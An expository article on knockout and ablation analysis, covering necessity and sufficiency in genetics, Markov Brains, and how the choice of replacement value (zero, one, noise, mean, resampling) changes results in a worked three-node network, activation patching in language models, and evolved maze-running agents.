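# Knockout analysis of evolved networks, and what a knocked-out state should become

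## What a knockout is, and why a silenced state needs a new value

In knockout analysis, an experimenter disables one part of a system and compares the system's behaviour before and after to find out what that part does. The method comes from genetics, where researchers delete or inactivate a gene and infer its role from how the altered organism differs from the unaltered "wild type". Neuroscientists apply the same reasoning to damaged or silenced brain tissue, using the term "lesion", and machine-learning researchers use the term "ablation". For an artificial network, the counterpart of the wild type is the intact network, which is the network before any knockout.

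A yeast experiment shows both the strength of the method and a difficulty with it. In *Decoupling gene functions from knockout effects by evolutionary analyses*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) deleted HAP4, a gene whose protein regulates other genes and is known to regulate mitochondria. After the deletion, 195 other genes changed their activity. Sixty-five clustered in related cellular processes that fit HAP4's known function. The other 130 were spread over unrelated processes, although their changes were about as large and as statistically solid. The researchers then crossed yeast strains to see which changes followed the missing gene through a population. About 26 per cent of the clustered changes were significantly heritable in this sense, compared with 0.8 per cent of the scattered ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scattered changes are largely ad hoc responses to the deletion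 and have little to do with what the gene evolved to do.

A knockout in any network can show an experimenter the same mixture of two effects, the loss of the knocked-out part's contribution and whatever the remaining parts do in a situation that does not normally arise.

### What a knockout can and cannot establish

Geneticists usually report such experiments in terms of necessity and sufficiency. *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019) defines a gene as necessary for a process if removing its function prevents the process, and as sufficient if adding or increasing its function makes the process occur in excess, or at a time or place where it normally does not. Critics had objected that formal logic uses "necessary and sufficient" differently, to define classes of objects. Anderson and Sternberg reply that in genetics the words are shorthand for the results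 of two different experiments, of which a knockout is the one that tests necessity.

When two genes can each do the same job, one of them may be sufficient for a process without being necessary, because the process survives its loss. This is called redundancy. When a process needs several genes in combination, each is necessary but none is sufficient. Anderson and Sternberg add a comparison with a car. Removing either the fuel or the accelerator pedal stops the car from running, so the two knockouts look alike. The difference appears only when someone adds fuel to a half-full tank or presses harder on the pedal, because only the pedal makes the car go faster. A knockout can therefore show that a part is necessary without showing whether it controls the process or merely permits it.

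Necessity and sufficiency also depend on the conditions of the experiment. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*, Grace Lindsay discusses the claim that a brainstem structure is sufficient for producing mouse cries. The mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords, and the circuits between the structure and the throat have to be in a suitable state, which the experimenter rarely measures. Likewise, a finding of "not necessary" means that an area is dispensable under a defined set of conditions. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for memory retrieval, and a researcher who relied on them could have missed that activating it is sufficient for retrieval.

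A knockout with no visible effect is the hardest kind to interpret. Tautz, Pallares and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mendel*, recount that when systematic gene knockouts became possible, disabling many of the targeted genes had no obvious effect, at least in the laboratory. Some of those genes have backups, and others matter only in environments that nobody tested, but Tautz and colleagues consider the question of why so many knockouts show no effect still largely unresolved. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, doubted the common practice of disabling one element at a time, because interactions and redundancies can hide how a system is organised. They set out to measure how misleading the resulting picture is.

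A knockout can therefore support only the claim that a particular behaviour needs a particular part, in the system and under the conditions tested. It does not show how the part contributes to the behaviour.

### What a part does, and why it is there

Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, separate two meanings of "function" that biologists often conflate. A component's causal role is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. Its selected effect is the contribution to survival and reproduction that explains why the component is there. For example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The noise is useful to a doctor, but it isn't why animals have hearts.

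Knockouts provide evidence about a part's causal role. The idea of function as causal role goes back to the philosopher Robert Cummins, who in the 1970s proposed explaining a system's capacity by the simpler capacities of its components and how they are organised. Critics found this too generous, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* reports. A bit of dirt stuck in a pipe may happen to work as a one-way valve, and on Cummins's account it seems to acquire a function. Cummins answered that a part's function depends on which capacity a researcher wants to explain. The heart is a pump in an explanation of circulation and a noise maker in an explanation of sound. An experimenter therefore has to choose which behaviour to measure before the knockout, because a part can matter for one behaviour and be irrelevant to another.

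The causal functional role of a part of a network is what that part contributes to the behaviour of the whole, as shown by intervening on it. This definition does not refer to the part's history.

### Markov Brains

This method suits networks produced by simulated evolution, because nobody designed them and there is no blueprint to consult. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) calls them "epistemically opaque" because researchers can write down logical rules that reproduce what such a network does and still not understand it on a fundamental level. These networks are also much easier to experiment on than organisms. An experimenter can disable every part in turn, restore it, and replay the same inputs as often as necessary. The network stays as the experimenter left it, unless the experimenter lets it evolve further or has built learning into it, whereas organisms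 adapt to the damage. In one yeast study that Tautz and colleagues describe, about two-thirds of 180 strains with measurable knockout effects returned to nearly normal fitness through mutations elsewhere in the genome.

The networks in question are often Markov Brains. A Markov Brain is an evolvable network of logic gates that read from and write to a shared list of states. Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Brains*, give the standard technical description. The list, which they call the state buffer, holds input states, hidden states and output states. A state, also called a node, is simply a number in this list, and before the first input every state is 0. One cycle of sensing and acting runs as follows:

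1. The simulated world writes what the agent senses into the input states.
2. Each gate reads the states to which its input connections point, and computes its outputs.
3. All gates write their outputs into the next version of the list at the same time.
4. The simulation reads the output states and moves the agent accordingly.

Some experimenters run steps 2 and 3 several times before the agent acts. Hidden states carry information from one update to the next, so the Brain has memory. Gates can also read the previous outputs, although experimenters sometimes prevent this by setting the output states to 0 before each update.

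A logic table determines a gate's outputs from its inputs. For example, a two-input AND gate returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. A gate can also have several outputs. Hintze and colleagues describe a two-input gate whose first output follows AND and whose second follows XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. If both inputs are 1, this gate writes 1 to one state and 0 to another. Gates usually have at most four inputs and four outputs. In a probabilistic gate, the table holds the probability of each possible output. A deterministic gate is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Other kinds of gate include timers, threshold gates and gates that contain a small neural network.

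Because evolution places the connections freely, two gates may write to the same state. The network then sums their outputs, so two gates that each write a 1 produce a 2. Older versions, with strictly binary states, combined the outputs with OR. Gates that need binary inputs treat any value above 0 as 1 and everything else as 0, so they read both 2 and 0.1 as 1. A neural-network gate receives the actual number.

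The genome is a list of up to 20,000 numbers. A program scans it from left to right for start codons, which are pairs of numbers that mark the beginning of a gene. For example, 43 followed by 212 marks a gene for a deterministic gate. The numbers after the codon give, in order, how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which states it reads and writes, and the content of its table. When a Brain reproduces, single numbers mutate, and there is typically a 20 per cent chance that a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers is deleted and a 20 per cent chance that one is copied elsewhere in the genome. Brains that perform better on the task leave more offspring. A population of 100 typically needs thousands of generations to settle on a solution.

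This process is one reason a gate's current role can differ from its history. A copied stretch of genome carries its gates with it whether or not they help, and Hintze and colleagues point out that extra components carry no penalty for a Brain. A gate may therefore be present without ever having raised the score, or it may have been useful to an ancestor and since lost its function. A knockout in the present network would show no contribution in either case, so it could not distinguish the two histories.

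### Genome, gate or state

Hintze and colleagues describe knockouts at three levels, where an experimenter removes a section of the genome, removes a gate, or silences a state. Removing a section of the genome is straightforward, but it can damage two gates at once, because a start codon can lie inside another gene and the same stretch of numbers then helps encode both gates.

Removing a gate is simpler still, because the Brain's own rules determine what happens next. The states it wrote to now receive only what other gates write, and a state that no gate writes to stays at 0. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) uses this kind of knockout on 98 Brains that had evolved to detect motion perfectly, with 7.92 gates each on average, and on 71 Brains that located sounds perfectly, with 9.14. In the motion detectors, the experimenters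 removed the gates one at a time and measured performance again after each removal. They counted a gate as essential if performance dropped and as redundant if it remained perfect. The redundant gates include both those with a backup and those that do nothing, since removing one gate at a time cannot distinguish them.

Removing a state is different, because other parts still read it. Gates would be left with what Hintze and colleagues call "connections to nowhere". Suppose the gate with an AND output and an XOR output reads a state X, which the experimenter wants to knock out, and a state Y, which stays. The gate's table has a row for every combination of X and Y, but none for a missing X. Replacing X with 0 is as faithful to the table as replacing it with 1, but the outputs differ. If the gate reads 0, its AND output is always 0 and its XOR output copies Y. If it reads 1, its AND output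 copies Y and its XOR output is the opposite of Y.

Ay (2020) describes the general problem in *Ingredients for robustness*. When some of a unit's n inputs are deleted, its original function does not determine what it computes from the inputs that remain. Without further assumptions, Ay writes, the new function "can be anything". Two mechanisms may produce the same outputs while all inputs are present but behave differently once an input is removed, so predicting the result requires knowing or assuming something about the mechanism.

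Ay assumes that the unit's tendency towards each output is a sum of terms, each involving some group of inputs, and that a knockout deletes every term that includes the missing input. For example, a simple model neuron has inputs x₁ to xₙ, each either −1 or +1, and outputs +1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wᵢxᵢ)), where the w's are connection weights. Knocking out input 3 means dropping w₃x₃ from the sum, which gives the same result as setting x₃ to 0, a value this input never takes in the intact neuron. So even a knockout that looks like pure removal can amount to choosing a value, possibly one that never occurs in normal operation.

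### What the remaining gates read instead

The experimenter therefore has to supply a replacement value, which the rest of the network reads in place of the knocked-out state. It has to be put back at every update, since the gates that write to the state would otherwise overwrite it. Hintze and colleagues name 0 as the next plausible choice once removal is ruled out, and mention 1 and a random number as alternatives. They add that the loss of function would depend on the kind of knockout, and leave the matter there. With the options that other researchers have used since, many of them in work on language models, the list is as follows:

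- Zero: the state is 0 at every update.
- One: the state is 1 at every update.
- Noise: the state takes a new random value at every update.
- Mean: the state is fixed at its average over a set of recorded inputs.
- Resampled value: the state takes the value it had when the network processed another input.
- Neutral value: each gate reads whatever leaves it computing as if that input were absent, for example 0 for an OR gate.
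- Least harmful value: the state is fixed at the constant that preserves as much of the network's performance as possible.

The effect of some of these knockouts depends on the type of gate that reads the state. Suppose a state is 1 in three out of ten updates and 0 in the rest, so its mean is 0.3. A binary gate reads 0.3 as 1, so for that gate, replacing the state with its mean is the same as replacing it with 1. Markov Brains can also contain ternary gates, which work with −1, 0 and 1 and treat everything between −1 and 1 as 0. For those gates, replacing the state with its mean is the same as replacing it with 0. Holding a state at 0 does not necessarily silence the gates that read it, because a NOT gate with that input outputs 1 at every update.

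Forcing a state to 0 also tests something different from forcing it to 1. *Inference of a Boolean Network From Causal Logic Implications* (Maheshwari, Assmann and Albert, 2022) translates necessity and sufficiency into rules for networks whose nodes are either on (1) or off (0). If node R is necessary for switching on node T, the rule for T has the form "R and ...", and holding R at 0 keeps T off whatever the other nodes do. If R is sufficient, the rule has the form "R or ...", and holding R at 1 keeps T on. Forcing a state to 0 therefore tests necessity, like deleting a gene. Forcing it to 1 is closer to a gain-of-function experiment in genetics, although both are listed as ways to knock out a state.

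## A three-node network knocked out in every way

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how much the replacement value matters. Each trial presents one bit, T, which is 1 in a quarter of trials, and the network has to report it. Node C is 1 in every trial, and nodes M1 and M2 each hold a copy of T. The output is C AND (M1 OR M2). The intact network's output always equals T, so its accuracy is 1. A network that always answered 0 would be right in 3/4 of trials.

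### Accuracy after each knockout

Holding C at 0 makes the output 0 in every trial, and accuracy falls to 3/4. Holding C at 1 changes nothing, because C is already always 1. If a fair coin toss sets C in each trial, half of the trials run as in the intact network and the other half output 0, so accuracy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8. Resampling C or replacing it with its mean always gives 1, so accuracy stays at 1.

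Holding M1 at 0 has no effect, because M2 still passes T to the output. Holding M1 at 1 forces the output to 1 in every trial, so accuracy is 1/4, the fraction of trials in which T is 1. Setting M1 by a coin flip gives an accuracy of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. A resampled M1 is 1 in a quarter of trials, so accuracy is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 13/16. The mean of M1 is 0.25, which counts as 1 in a binary gate, so accuracy is again 1/4. The results for M2 are identical.

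With M1 and M2 both knocked out, nothing in the network depends on T any more. If the output is 1 in a fraction r of trials, accuracy is r × 1/4 + (1 − r) × 3/4, or 3/4 − r/2. Setting both nodes to 0 gives r = 0, and setting both to 1 or both to their means gives r = 1. Replacing both with coin flips gives r = 3/4, because the OR gate outputs 0 only when both coins show 0. If M1 and M2 take their values from two different trials, r = 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. If both take their values from the same other trial, they are always equal, so r = 1/4.

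| Replacement value | C | M1 | M1 and M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Fair coin | 7/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Mean, read by a binary gate | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Resampled, each node separately | 1 | 13/16 | 17/32 |
| Resampled, both from the same other trial | – | – | 5/8 |

An experimenter who sets knocked-out nodes to 0 would conclude that C matters and M1 does not, while one who sets them to 1 would conclude the opposite. If the knocked-out node is 1 with probability q, regardless of T, accuracy is 3/4 + q/4 for C and 1 − 3q/4 for M1. C therefore looks more important when q is below 1/4, and M1 does when q is above it. Even if a fair coin sets the value, knocking out M1 reduces accuracy three times as much as knocking out C (3/8 against 1/8). Shapley values, which average a node's effect over many combinations of knockouts, also depend on the replacement value.

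The last column shows a different problem. In all six joint knockouts the output carries no information about T, yet accuracy ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. Accuracy varies only because some of the knocked-out networks output 1 more often than others, and the correct output is 0 in most trials. A network that scores 3/4 here has kept no more of its function than one that scores 1/4.

### Neutral values

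The ranking of C and M1 reverses because they feed into different gates. An OR gate with one input at 0 computes the OR of its other inputs, so 0 is its neutral value. The neutral value is 1 for an AND gate and 0 for an XOR gate, where an input of 1 would invert the result.

For AND and OR, the value that is not neutral overrides all the other inputs. A single 0 forces an AND gate to 0, and a single 1 forces an OR gate to 1. *Robustness, Canalyzing Functions and Systems Design* (Rauh and Ay, 2014) discusses such functions, which biologists call "canalyzing". Holding one input constant therefore either leaves the rest of the gate working normally or disables the gate. Setting C to 0 disables its gate, while setting M1 to 0 is neutral. With 1 as the replacement value, the effects are reversed.

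An experimenter could give each node its own neutral value, 1 for C and 0 for M1. Neither knockout would then have any effect. This result correctly shows that a network built without C, or without M1, would report T just as well, but it doesn't show what would happen if C failed and became 0.

This solution fails when a node feeds more than one kind of gate. Suppose M1 also feeds an AND gate. Holding M1 at 0 is neutral for the OR gate but forces the AND gate to 0, and holding it at 1 is neutral for the AND gate but forces the OR gate to 1. Neither constant can therefore represent M1's absence for both gates. The Markov Brain gate with one AND output and one XOR output has the same conflict between its two outputs.

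The experimenter can avoid the conflict by knocking out connections instead of nodes, so that each gate receives its own neutral value. This requires knowing what every gate computes, and some gates have no neutral value for some of their inputs. For example, a gate may use one input, the selector, to choose which of two others to pass on. Fixing the selector at 0 makes the gate ignore one of them, and fixing it at 1 makes it ignore the other, so neither value is neutral.

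### Cutting a connection

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, think of a connection as a wire. Cutting it leaves an open end that still needs an input. They feed that end random values with the same frequencies as the values the wire normally carries, because someone with access to only this wire could observe only those frequencies. They compare this to doctors giving out a vaccine at random while keeping the share of vaccinated patients the same, which breaks the link between wanting the vaccine and getting it.

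When they cut several wires, they draw a value for each open end independently, as in the "each node separately" row of the table. They justify this with a gate that computes X XOR Z when X and Z are always equal, so its output is always 0. If both open ends receive values from the same other trial, those values are also equal, so the output is still 0 and cutting both wires seems to have no effect. If M1 and M2 fed such a gate, resampling them separately would reveal the cut, because the gate would output 1 in 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 of trials.

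Drawing M1 and M2 separately, however, produces combinations such as M1 = 1 with M2 = 0, which never occur in the intact network. Resampling both nodes from the same trial keeps them consistent with each other and breaks only their link to the current T, so it suits the question of how the network uses the information in M1 and M2. Separate resampling also tests whether the gate relies on M1 and M2 being equal.

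Janzing and colleagues define the strength of a set of connections as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the system's behaviour before and after the connections are cut. For the three-node network, treated as a single gate, the connection from M1 has a strength of 3/4 × log₂(4/3), or about 0.31 bits. The connections from M1 and M2 together have a strength of about 0.92 bits, and the connection from C has a strength of 0. C's connection has no strength because Janzing and colleagues chose to measure factual influence, the effect of changes that do occur, and C never changes. They also considered channel capacity, a measure of potential influence that includes the effects of values a node rarely or never takes. The network would fail if C ever took the value 0, but factual influence doesn't count that effect.

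### Knocking out and restoring

The same difference between AND and OR arises in the search for circuits in language models, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two procedures. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on a normal input and replaces internal values with "corrupted" ones, such as 0 or values from an altered input. In denoising, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted version and restores normal values. Chen and colleagues prove that noising finds all the inputs of an AND gate but not all those of an OR gate, and that denoising does the reverse. Both procedures find all the inputs of a gate that adds.

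*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why, using an example in which two components, A and B, feed a third. If an AND gate joins them, corrupting either one changes the output. If both are corrupted, restoring only one does not repair the output, because the other is still corrupted. If an OR gate joins them, corrupting only one has no effect, because the other is intact, and if both are corrupted, restoring one is enough to repair the output.

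Chen and colleagues assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an adding gate if both do. In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions, all of them necessary.

This result depends on which value counts as normal. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme and treats all gates as starting at 1, so corrupting means changing a 1 to a 0 and restoring means changing a 0 to a 1. M1 and M2 start at 1 only when T is 1. If the normal trial instead has T = 0 and the corrupted values come from a trial with T = 1, corrupting M1 alone changes the output from 0 to 1, so noising finds M1. Restoring M1 alone in the corrupted trial leaves the output at 1, because M2 is still 1. An OR gate behaves like an AND gate for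 the value 0, since it outputs 0 only if all its inputs are 0. M1 and M2 are backups for each other when the network should output 1, but not when it should output 0.

Gates further along can also hide an effect, so Chen and colleagues analyze only gates that connect directly to the output. In the three-node network, M1 and M2 reach the output only through the AND gate that reads C. If all three nodes start at 0, restoring any one of them leaves accuracy at 3/4. Accuracy returns to 1 only if C is restored together with M1 or M2.

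### Networks that add their inputs

In most artificial neural networks, a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs instead of looking them up in a logic table. Zero represents "absent" better in these networks, because adding 0 leaves a sum unchanged. Another reason to use zero, given in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), is that an all-zero input produces an all-zero output if the units have no constant offsets and their nonlinear steps turn 0 into 0. Even with offsets, the output is often near zero, which makes zero a "reasonable, although arbitrary" choice. The paper also notes that a replacement value has to be a valid input, so the network cannot distinguish a missing input from one that happens to have that value. M1, for example, is 0 in three-quarters of trials without any knockout.

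Zero adds nothing to a sum, but setting an input to zero can still disrupt the unit that computes the sum. The three-node network could consist of a single unit that outputs 1 if 2C + M1 + M2 is at least 3. For every combination of zeros and ones, this gives the same output as C AND (M1 OR M2). Holding C at 0 removes a constant 2 from the sum, which then never reaches 3, and accuracy falls to 3/4. C carries no information about T, but the threshold of 3 is set for C's usual contribution of 2. Deleting C and lowering the threshold to 1 would leave the output unchanged in every trial. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from losing a constant, which replacing C with its mean would have preserved.

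Setting M1 to its mean has a different effect here than it has on binary gates. The unit uses the value 0.25 directly, so the sum is 2.25 when T is 0 and 3.25 when T is 1. The threshold of 3 still separates the two cases, and accuracy is 1 instead of 1/4. But this depends on the exact threshold. A threshold of 2.2 would give the same outputs as 3 for every combination of zeros and ones, but a sum of 2.25 would exceed it, so the unit would always output 1 and accuracy would drop to 1/4.

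### A function for every knockout

Rauh and Ay formalize Ay's point that a unit's intact function does not determine what the unit computes after a knockout. They describe an intact unit with n inputs by a function κ, which gives the probability of each output for every combination of input values. For every set A of inputs that could remain after a knockout, they specify another function, κ_A, which depends only on the inputs in A. They call these functions together the unit's functional modalities. A unit with three inputs has eight of them, including the intact function and the one for when all three inputs are missing.

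An observer of the intact three-node network cannot learn all of κ, because only two of the eight combinations of C, M1 and M2 ever occur: 1, 0, 0 when T is 0, and 1, 1, 1 when T is 1. Any logic table that outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second is perfectly accurate, whatever its other six rows contain, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such tables. One of them is C AND M1 AND M2. In that network, holding M1 at 0 lowers accuracy to 3/4 and holding it at 1 has no effect, so M1 behaves exactly as C does.

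The whole family can also be written as a single function. Rauh and Ay give every input an additional value that means "knocked out", so a node that is absent is not confused with one that is off. The modeler still has to decide what the unit does when it receives that value.

Rauh and Ay also describe a rule that drops a neuron's missing inputs from its weighted sum and multiplies the remaining weights by n/|A|, where n is the original number of inputs and |A| is the number that remain. For example, a neuron with four inputs of −1 or +1, all with weight 1, that fires if their sum exceeds 3.5 computes AND, because it fires only when all four inputs are +1. If one input is dropped and the weights stay the same, the sum can reach at most 3 and the neuron never fires. Multiplying the remaining weights by 4/3 raises that maximum to 4, so the neuron computes the AND of the three remaining inputs.

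The neuron computes OR if its threshold is −3.5. Dropping an input then makes it always fire, while rescaling makes it compute the OR of the other three. When all weights are equal, rescaling has the same effect as replacing the missing input with the average of the remaining ones. That average changes from trial to trial, so it can be neutral for both neurons even though no constant is neutral for both.

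Ay also considers the least a unit could lose if it made the best use of its remaining inputs after a knockout. This unavoidable loss is the information that the missing inputs give about the output beyond what the remaining inputs give. In the three-node network, it is 0 for C alone, 0 for M1 alone, and about 0.81 bits for M1 and M2 together, which is all the information in T. Any further loss comes from how the network handles the replacement value, and one approach to knockouts looks for the constant that does the least harm. But a loss of 0 does not show that a node is idle. Ay warns that knockouts do not easily reveal the internal mechanisms of a robust system.

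A model of the yeast cell cycle shows that the actual response to a knockout can be much worse than the best possible one. In *Knockouts, Robustness and Cell Cycles*, Boldhaus, Bertschinger and colleagues (2010) studied a network of 11 nodes, representing proteins or groups of proteins, that runs through a fixed sequence of 13 on-off patterns. For five of the nodes, the other ten hold enough information to continue the sequence. But when the researchers removed each node in turn from the actual wiring, the sequence survived only the loss of CDH1. They then examined all of the roughly 5 × 10³⁴ wirings of this type that produce the same sequence, and found that in about 99 per cent of them the sequence does not survive the loss of any single node.

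### Gene networks, where zero is the same as removal

In some models of gene regulation, holding a node at 0 has the same effect as removing it. Boldhaus, Greil and Klemm (2011), in *Prediction of lethal and synthetically lethal knock-outs in regulatory networks*, simulate networks in which every node is on (1) or off (0). A connection has weight +1 if it enhances its target and −1 if it suppresses it. A node switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, switches off if the sum is negative, and otherwise keeps its state.

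A node is knocked out by deleting its outgoing connections. For all other nodes, this is equivalent to holding the node at 0, because a node at 0 adds nothing to any sum. Zero also has a biological meaning, since the product of a knocked-out gene is missing from the cell. The equivalence holds only if the model represents "off" as 0. If off were −1, an off node would subtract its weight from every sum it enters, while a node without outgoing connections would not change those sums.

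Even in these models, a zero knockout misses the contribution of any node that is normally 0, just as replacement with 1 misses C's. A network's function here is a particular pattern of on and off nodes that stays the same from one update to the next, and a knockout is lethal if it disrupts this pattern. Knocking out a node that is already off is therefore never lethal. On average half of the nodes are off, so at most half of single knockouts can be lethal. In the densest random networks, about 41 per cent were.

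With 0 as the replacement value, M1 and M2 show what geneticists call synthetic lethality, in which losing either of two parts is harmless but losing both is not. Boldhaus and colleagues tried to predict such pairs from the wiring alone, without knowing which connections enhance and which suppress. The share of targets that two nodes have in common predicted such pairs well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 in sparse random networks, compared with 0.89 for the best possible prediction from the wiring alone.

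They also found the reverse, pairs in which losing either node alone is lethal but losing both is harmless. These pairs were more common than synthetically lethal pairs in dense random networks. This can happen when two nodes push the same targets in opposite directions, so that losing both restores the balance.

### Avida, where an instruction can do nothing

Instructions in evolved computer programs can also be knocked out, by replacing them with null instructions, which do nothing. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), using Avida, a software platform in which self-copying programs mutate and compete for processing time. Programs earned extra time by performing logic functions. The most complex was EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 at each position where they match. In one population, the first program to perform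 EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced each one in turn with a null instruction and recorded which functions the program lost. Replacing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions.

The experimenters did not have to choose a replacement value, because an instruction corresponds to a gate, not a state. The virtual processor moves past a null instruction and leaves its registers, the slots where it stores values, unchanged. A later instruction that would have read the missing result reads the register's old content instead, so the replacement value comes from the program's own earlier steps.

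The null instruction must also not affect neighbouring instructions. Not every "no operation" instruction in Avida meets this requirement. For example, when nop-A directly follows a logic instruction, it acts as a modifier that helps determine which registers the logic instruction uses.

Redundancy causes the same difficulty in the evolved programs of Lenski and colleagues as in the three-node network. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. For the first program to perform it in each, the researchers counted the instructions needed by replacing one at a time, and the counts ranged from 17 to 43. The shortest program they could write by hand needed 19. The program with the count of 17 was partly redundant, so single replacements had missed some of the instructions it used. Lenski and colleagues therefore treat all these counts as minimum estimates. In the three-node network, removing the gate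 that writes M1 would also give an incomplete result, because M1 would stay at 0 and M2 would still deliver T.

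## A maze-running agent: forcing each state to zero and to one

An experimenter who does not know which value should replace a binary state can try both. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) did this in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, using Markov Brains that steer a simulated agent through a maze. They mainly aimed to compare measures of network complexity, and they used knockouts to work out how the evolved networks solved the task.

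The maze is a series of parallel walls at varying distances, each with one door at a random position. While the agent stands in a doorway, one of its sensors reads 1 if the next door is to the right, and 0 if it is straight ahead or to the left. The signal disappears when the agent leaves the doorway but is useful only at the next wall, so an agent that uses it has to remember it.

The agent cannot turn, and its whole Brain consists of 12 binary states:

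| States | Role |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | Sensors for obstacles in front, to the front left and to the front right |
| 3 | Sensor for the door signal |
| 4, 5 | Sensors for a side wall on the left and on the right |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | Internal states |
| 10, 11 | Motors: 10 alone moves the agent right, 11 alone moves it left, both move it forward, neither leaves it in place |

The gates are probabilistic, with up to four inputs and three outputs. If several gates write to the same state, an OR combines their outputs. All states return to 0 before the new outputs arrive, so a state stays at 1 for more than one update only if some gate keeps writing a 1 to it.

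Edlund and colleagues ran evolution 64 times. Each run began with 300 random genomes, each encoding about 12 gates, and lasted 50,000 generations. An agent had 300 time steps in the maze. At each step it earned more the closer it was to the last door, plus a point for every time it had already passed that door. The maze changed every 100 generations so agents could not adapt to one layout. To measure how well a network had learned the task in general, the researchers ran it ten times in each of ten unfamiliar mazes and expressed the result as a percentage of the best attainable score.

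The best network reached 88 per cent. At generation 2,000 its ancestor walked through any door directly in front of it but otherwise wandered at random, and scored 16 per cent. By generation 14,000 the lineage could keep moving in one direction along a wall and reverse at the side walls, which raised the score to 48 per cent. The lineage began to store the door signal around generation 15,000.

### Four knockouts for each state

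Edlund and colleagues knocked out each state in four ways, which they call "always read 0", "always read 1", "always write 0" and "always write 1". Read knockouts change what the gates receive from the state, while write knockouts change what the gates put into it.

The maze sets the sensor values and gates cannot write to them, so write knockouts of a sensor do nothing, but read knockouts can do harm. For a motor state that no gate reads, only write knockouts can have an effect. If state 10 is always 0, for example, the agent can only move left or stand still, so it never gets through a door. If state 10 is always 1, it can only move right or forward.

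Read and write knockouts of an internal state should give nearly the same result, because gates read from it only what other gates wrote one update earlier. The two differ for a motor state that gates also read. A read knockout removes the feedback from the motor state to the rest of the network but leaves the gates in control of the agent's movements, while a write knockout changes both the feedback and the movements. Comparing the two can separate a motor state's use as memory from its use for movement.

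Some networks hold a state at a fixed value, which lets gates select particular rows of their tables. If that value is 1, forcing the gates to read 1 changes nothing, but forcing them to read 0 makes them use the wrong rows. The researchers therefore interpret harm from only one of the two read knockouts as a sign that the network uses the state as a fixed value, and harm from both as a sign that the state stores or processes information.

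Part of this rule follows logically. If both knockouts do harm, the state must vary, because holding a state at the value it always has cannot change anything. But the state need not carry information about the maze. The agent at generation 2,000 wandered at random, and one state could in principle have supplied the randomness. Fixing that state at either value might send the agent the same way at every wall until it got stuck, so both knockouts would do harm even though the state stored nothing.

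The knockouts also showed that the network in one of the 64 runs used the door signal, even though it never scored above 60 per cent. An agent cannot exceed 70 per cent without using the signal, so a score above that is evidence that it does, but an agent can use the signal and still score lower.

### How node 9 steers the best agent

The best network uses a single internal state, node 9, as memory. Nodes 6, 7 and 8 are connected to the rest of the network, but knocking out any one of them had no effect on the score. Edlund and colleagues report this without giving the scores, and suggest that the three nodes may have been useful earlier in evolution. They could check this by repeating the knockouts on the network's line of ancestors, which their simulation preserves. Single knockouts also can't show whether nodes 6, 7 and 8 back each other up, but forcing all three at once would test that.

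Node 9 steers the agent as follows:

1. In a doorway, node 9 becomes 0 if the door signal is 1, and becomes 1 otherwise.
2. A connection from node 9 back to itself preserves this value until the agent reaches the next wall.
3. At the wall, the agent goes right if node 9 is 0 and left if it is 1.
4. Once the agent is moving along the wall, node 9 returns to 1. Motor state 11, which also feeds back to itself, now keeps the agent moving in the same direction.
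5. If the agent meets a side wall on its right, sensor 5 switches on motor 11, which switches off motor 10, and the agent moves left. If it meets a side wall on its left, sensor 4 sets node 9 to 0, which switches motor 11 off and motor 10 on, and the agent moves right.
6. When the agent is in front of a door, it moves forward.

This account implies that both knockouts of node 9 should harm the agent's performance, as the rule requires for a memory. With node 9 held at 0, the agent would go right at every wall, even when the next door was on the left. With node 9 held at 1, it would always go left and could not reverse at the left side wall, because reversing there depends on node 9 becoming 0. The second knockout would therefore disrupt both remembering the door signal and turning back from a wall, and the drop in score would not show how much each contributed.

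A network from another run, which scored 74 per cent, uses its node 9 differently. The node is normally 1, which in effect represents the next door being on the left. A door signal of 1 switches it to 0, where it stays until the agent starts moving right. It then returns to 1, but this has no effect as long as the agent keeps moving right. Forcing this node to either 0 or 1 should also harm performance. The rule would correctly identify a memory in each network but would not show that the two memories work differently.

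### Deleting gates and changing table entries

Only nine of the best network's 17 gates matter. Five of the nine have three inputs and one output, and the other four are NOT gates. Edlund and colleagues first deleted each gate in turn, which identified the important gates that had no substitute. But the nine include two redundant pairs, and when one gate in a pair is deleted, the other can still perform its function. Single deletions may therefore have identified only five of the nine.

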